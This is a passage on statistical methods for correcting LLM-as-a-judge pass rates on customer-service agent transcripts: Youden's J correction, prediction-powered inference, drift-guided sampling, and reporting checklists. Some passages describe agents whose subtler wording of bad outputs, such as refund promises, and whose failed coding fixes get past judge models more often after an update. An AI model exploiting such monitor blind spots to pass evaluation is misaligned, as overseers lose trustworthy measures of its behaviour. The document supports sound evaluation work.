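The denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is called Youden's *J*. It equals the share of good transcripts that the judge passes minus the share of bad ones that it passes. If the judge passes 95% of the good ones and 90% of the bad ones, *J* is .05 and the overall pass rate must lie between 90% and 95%. An observed rate of 92% then gives a corrected rate of 40%, and 93% gives 60%, so a difference of ten verdicts in 1,000 changes the corrected rate by 20 points. When *J* is zero, the judge passes good and bad transcripts equally often, and no formula can recover the true rate from its verdicts.

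### Uncertainty in the error rates

The shop has to estimate the judge's error rates, which adds uncertainty. Suppose careful readers label a random 100 of the 1,000 transcripts.

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers pass | 62 | 4 | 66 |
| Readers fail | 17 | 17 | 34 |
| Total | 79 | 21 | 100 |

The estimated sensitivity is 62/66, or .94, and the estimated specificity is .50, so the corrected rate is 68%. If the judge had passed one more of the 66 that the readers passed, the corrected rate would have been 66%.

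Lee and colleagues combine the three sources of uncertainty in one formula. Write *p* for the observed pass rate on *n* transcripts, *t* for the corrected rate, *a* for sensitivity, *b* for specificity, and *m*₁ and *m*₀ for the numbers of transcripts that readers passed and failed. Then

variance = [*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *t*²*a*(1 − *a*)/*m*₁ + (1 − *t*)²*b*(1 − *b*)/*m*₀] / *J*².

For the shop, this gives a 95% interval extending about 16 points either side of 68%. Lee and colleagues' published interval also has small-sample adjustments, which barely change the result here. If the shop knew both error rates exactly, the margin would be only 6 points. More than half of the variance comes from the specificity, which was estimated from 34 transcripts.

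The readers' 100 labels alone give 66%, with a margin of 9 points, so the correction added 900 verdicts and produced a less precise answer. To reach a margin of 5 points, the shop would need about 345 human labels without the correction, or roughly 900 with it, no matter how many transcripts the judge read.

Lee and colleagues worked out when the correction beats using human labels alone. If a judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about .85 for the correction to help, and even then it helps only when the true rate is close to 50%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two responses, was accurate enough, though GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

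### Prediction-powered inference

Another method avoids dividing by *J*. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine a small labelled set with a model's predictions and assume nothing about how accurate the model is. For a pass rate, a pass counts as 1 and a fail as 0, and

estimate = judge's average over all transcripts + average of (human label − judge's verdict) on the labelled ones.

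The judge passed 80% of the 1,000 transcripts. On the 100 labelled ones, the judge passed 79 and the readers passed 66, so the judge's pass rate was 13 percentage points higher than the readers'. Subtracting those 13 points from 80% gives an estimated true pass rate of 67%.

*PPI++* (2023) adds a weight, λ, that controls how much the judge counts:

estimate = readers' average + λ × (judge's average over all transcripts − judge's average on the labelled ones).

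The estimate is the readers' 66% when λ is 0 and the 67% above when λ is 1. The evaluator chooses the λ that gives the smallest variance, which is about .6 for the shop. If the judge's verdicts were unrelated to the readers', the best λ would be close to 0, and the estimate would be about as precise as one from the readers alone.

| Method | Estimate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 80% | 2 points |
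| Readers' 100 labels alone | 66% | 9 points |
| Correction by sensitivity and specificity | 68% | 16 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 67% | 9 points |
| The same with λ = .6 | 67% | 8 points |

The judge alone has the narrowest margin and the worst estimate, because its margin allows for chance but not for the judge's mistakes.

### Which method does better

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that in large samples prediction-powered inference is more precise than the correction unless the judge is perfect. In their simulations with a weak judge, whose sensitivity and specificity were both .6, the correction's intervals were about ten times as wide as those of tuned prediction-powered inference. They also compared the methods on Chatbot Arena votes, using human labels for a tenth of the comparisons. The correction's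 90% intervals averaged 76 to 96 points wide out of a possible 100, while those of the tuned version averaged 27 to 30.

The proof assumes that the labelled transcripts are a random sample of the ones the shop wants to know about. Lee and colleagues prefer the correction because it can stay accurate when the true pass rate changes. Suppose the shop keeps last month's 100 labels, and its agent improves until it keeps its character in 90% of conversations. If the judge's error rates are the same as before, it passes about 90% of the new transcripts. The correction gives 90%, which is right. Prediction-powered inference still subtracts 13 points and gives 77%. That subtraction is now too large, because a judge that wrongly passes half of the bad transcripts makes fewer such mistakes when there are fewer bad transcripts.

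Prediction-powered inference, preferably tuned, is the better choice when the labels are fresh and random. With old labels, only correcting for the judge's error rates can work, and only if those rates have stayed the same.

Neither method makes a poor judge a good substitute for human readers. With unlimited verdicts, a judge can reduce the number of human labels needed by a fraction roughly equal to the square of its correlation with those labels. In the shop's table that correlation is .51, so the reduction is at most 26%. *The RAT* (2026), which evaluates systems that answer questions from retrieved documents, reports a similar limit. Its judges passed many wrong answers, and even large numbers of their labels couldn't replace modest numbers of human ones.

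### Using drift scores to choose what people read

Readers who label transcripts at random spend much of their limited time on ones the judge got right. *Active Statistical Inference* (2024) proposes labelling more of the items on which a model's prediction is uncertain. Readers could similarly label more of the transcripts with high drift scores if the judge makes more mistakes on them.

Suppose the drift alarm flags 250 of the 1,000 transcripts. The shop labels 50 of the flagged transcripts and 50 of the 750 unflagged ones, so each labelled transcript stands for 5 flagged or 15 unflagged transcripts. Readers find that the judge wrongly passed 20 of the flagged 50 and 2 of the unflagged 50, and wrongly failed none. The estimated number of wrong passes is 20 × 5 + 2 × 15 = 130, which lowers the pass rate from the judge's 80% to 67%. Without the weights, the shop would subtract the raw 22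 wrong passes per 100 and report 58%.

The same calculation works when transcripts have different chances of selection. The evaluator divides each human-minus-judge difference by that transcript's chance of selection, adds up the results, divides by the total number of transcripts, and adds the answer to the judge's average. The evaluator has to record those chances when drawing the sample, because nobody can work them out later if someone picked transcripts that looked interesting.

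*Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (Li, Zrnic and Candès, 2025) gives a variance formula for this design. The formula gives the shop a margin of about 6.3 points, compared with 7.3 if it had labelled 100 transcripts at random. The variance is lowest when each transcript's chance of being sampled is proportional to the square root of the judge's expected squared error on it. The judge got 40% of the transcripts with an alarm wrong and 4% of the rest, so the ideal is to sample the first group about √10, or 3.2, times as heavily as the second. The shop sampled it three times as heavily.

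The gain disappears if the alarm predicts the judge's mistakes poorly. If the judge were wrong about 13% of both groups, the same design would have a margin of 8.1 points, wider than with random sampling. The margin would be wider still if the judge's mistakes were mostly in transcripts with low drift, as they might be with politely worded refund promises. The estimate would still be right on average, but a single wrong pass in the lightly sampled group would move it by 1.5 points.

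Guided sampling can do worse than random sampling when the uncertainty scores are poor, as it did on survey data about approval of a presidential candidate. Li, Zrnic and Candès address this by mixing the guided sampling probabilities with equal ones, using estimates of the model's errors to set the proportions. On the same survey data, the mixture did better than either method alone.

### Using drift scores to predict human ratings

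A drift score can also help to predict what a reader would say about transcripts nobody has read. Ryan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AutoMetrics*, built a system that finds such predictors and combines them by regression:

1. A language model writes new grading criteria for the task, and the system adds suitable measures from a bank of 48 existing ones.
2. The system scores the labelled examples on every measure and puts the scores on a common scale.
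3. It weights each measure by how strongly it varies with the human ratings, a method called partial least squares.
4. It keeps the five measures with the largest weights and fits the regression again.

A drift score could be one of the measures. With a single combined predictor, as here, each measure's weight is proportional to its correlation with the human ratings. If a judge's grade correlates with those ratings at .6 and the drift score at −.3, the combined score before rescaling is 2 × grade − drift. A transcript one standard deviation above average in grade and two above in drift would get an average prediction.

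About 80 labels were enough for *AutoMetrics* to reach most of its accuracy, but that accuracy was modest. On five tasks, including travel planning and product descriptions, its predictions had a Kendall correlation of .15 to .38 with human ratings when Qwen3-32B was the judge model. Kendall correlation is the share of item pairs that two sets of ratings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. Ignoring ties, .38 means that the predictions put 69% of pairs in the same order as the human ratings. Using the same model as an ordinary judge gave .03 to .33. With GPT-4o-mini, *AutoMetrics* failed on travel planning (−.03), which had only 37 training examples.

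None of the tasks concerned character, so the shop would have to test whether a drift score adds anything to a judge's grade. With few labels and many measures, some will match the ratings by chance. Ryan and colleagues also found that measures built with one judge model did worse when a different one ran them, so the shop would need to refit the regression after changing judges.

Predictions this weak shouldn't replace readers, but they can take the judge's place in the formula for prediction-powered inference, where the human labels correct their errors. The shop should use separate sets of labels to fit the regression and to compute the correction. Otherwise the predictions will look too accurate on the labelled transcripts, and the correction will be too small.

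A drift score can save human labels even if it correlates negatively with readers' verdicts. In *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) studied comparisons between machine translation systems and found that the share of human labels saved is roughly the squared correlation between two sets of differences: how much better people rate one system's translation than the other's, and how much better the metric rates it. Because the correlation is squared, its sign doesn't matter. A drift score that correlated with readers' verdicts at −.5 could save about a quarter of the labels.

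### When the agent changes

When the shop updates its agent and wants to know whether the new version is better, the judge's error rates estimated from old labels may not apply, even though the judge is the same. The new agent may make different mistakes, and they may be harder to spot.

Suppose the true pass rate stays at 66%, but the new agent words its refund promises more subtly, and the judge now passes 70% of the bad transcripts instead of 50%. The judge's overall pass rate rises from 79% to 86%, a false improvement of 7 points. Correcting the new figure with the old error rates gives about 82%, which raises the false improvement to more than 15 points, because the correction divides the change by a *J* of .44.

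The same thing happens with real agents. Li's *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) compared successive versions of coding agents on 250 software problems, where running the software's tests shows whether a fix works. The judges' verdicts misstated the difference between versions by 3.8 points. Correcting the new version's verdicts with the judges' error rates on the old version raised the error to 19.5 points. The judges also passed a larger share of the failed fixes from more capable agents. Regrading the old labelled set wouldn't have revealed the problem, because it only shows whether the judge has changed.

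Using one labelled set to correct the estimates for two models can reverse their order. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions, where Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate. With shared labels, the corrected estimates put Gemma 33 points behind with one judge and 22 points behind with another, and both intervals excluded zero. The judges could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones (*J* was .09 for one judge and .18 for the other). Tuned prediction-powered inference, with separate labels for each model, got the order right but overestimated Gemma's lead at 13 to 15 points, and three of its four intervals missed the true difference.

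The shop can test whether its old correction still holds by labelling a small sample from the new agent. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) checks whether the corrected scores still match the trusted labels on average. If they don't, the evaluator makes a new correction or reports no absolute level. The old correction held for three of the systems tested and failed for one designed to be unhelpful, where the scores were off by .31. The trusted labels came from GPT-5, though, so the experiment doesn't show how well the test works with human labels.

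A small sample can also miss a change that matters. With 25 labels, the margin of error on the shop's average human-minus-judge difference would be about 17 points. A shift of 10 points could easily go unnoticed, so passing the test is weak evidence that the old correction is safe.

Li recommends labelling the same tasks for both versions of an agent. The shop could run the old and new agents with the same 80 simulated customers and have readers label all 160 transcripts. With 80 labelled tasks, adding a judge to this comparison narrowed Li's intervals by only 5%. Two versions of an agent mostly succeed and fail on the same tasks, which leaves little difference for a judge to predict.

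### When the human labels are wrong

Every method here estimates the share of transcripts that the shop's readers would pass. Suppose the readers passed 66 of the 100 transcripts but overlooked a refund promise in 6 of those 66. The true rate in the sample is 60%, yet the shop would still report about 67%. Labelling another 1,000 transcripts in the same way would narrow the interval around the wrong figure.

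Lee and colleagues assume that people agree on each label or have a fixed way of settling disputes. That is reasonable for some tasks, such as comparing answers with a reference answer. Trained annotators did this in *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025), and the average kappa between two people was .80. Readers have agreed far less on whether a line is in character. If they still disagree about "No worries!" after the shop has defined "formal", the shop could estimate the average share of readers who would pass a transcript instead of treating one reader's label as the truth.

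### What to publish

Fiedler gives a checklist for reporting results from judge models. Adapted to character, and with the labels and drift scores added, a report should include:

- the written standard for a pass, and the versions of the agent, the judge model and its prompt
- the judge's uncorrected pass rate and the number of transcripts
- how many transcripts people labelled, which version of the agent produced them, and each transcript's chance of selection
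- the table of human labels against the judge's verdicts, with sensitivity, specificity and *J*, and an interval for each
- how often readers agreed before discussion, and how they settled disputes
- the estimation method, including λ if there is one, and an interval that covers uncertainty in the correction as well as in the pass rate
- for a comparison of two agents, separate error rates for each and the difference in *J*, with an interval
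- if a drift score guided the sampling or the predictions, its formula, reference and threshold, and its correlation with the human labels

Han and colleagues warn against relying on a correlation instead of such a table, because a correlation doesn't show whether a judge is consistently too harsh or too lenient.

The shop could then report its main result this way: "We estimate that our readers would pass 67% of this agent's conversations (95% interval 58% to 76%), based on 1,000 judge verdicts and 100 human labels from the same version. The judge model alone passed 80%."
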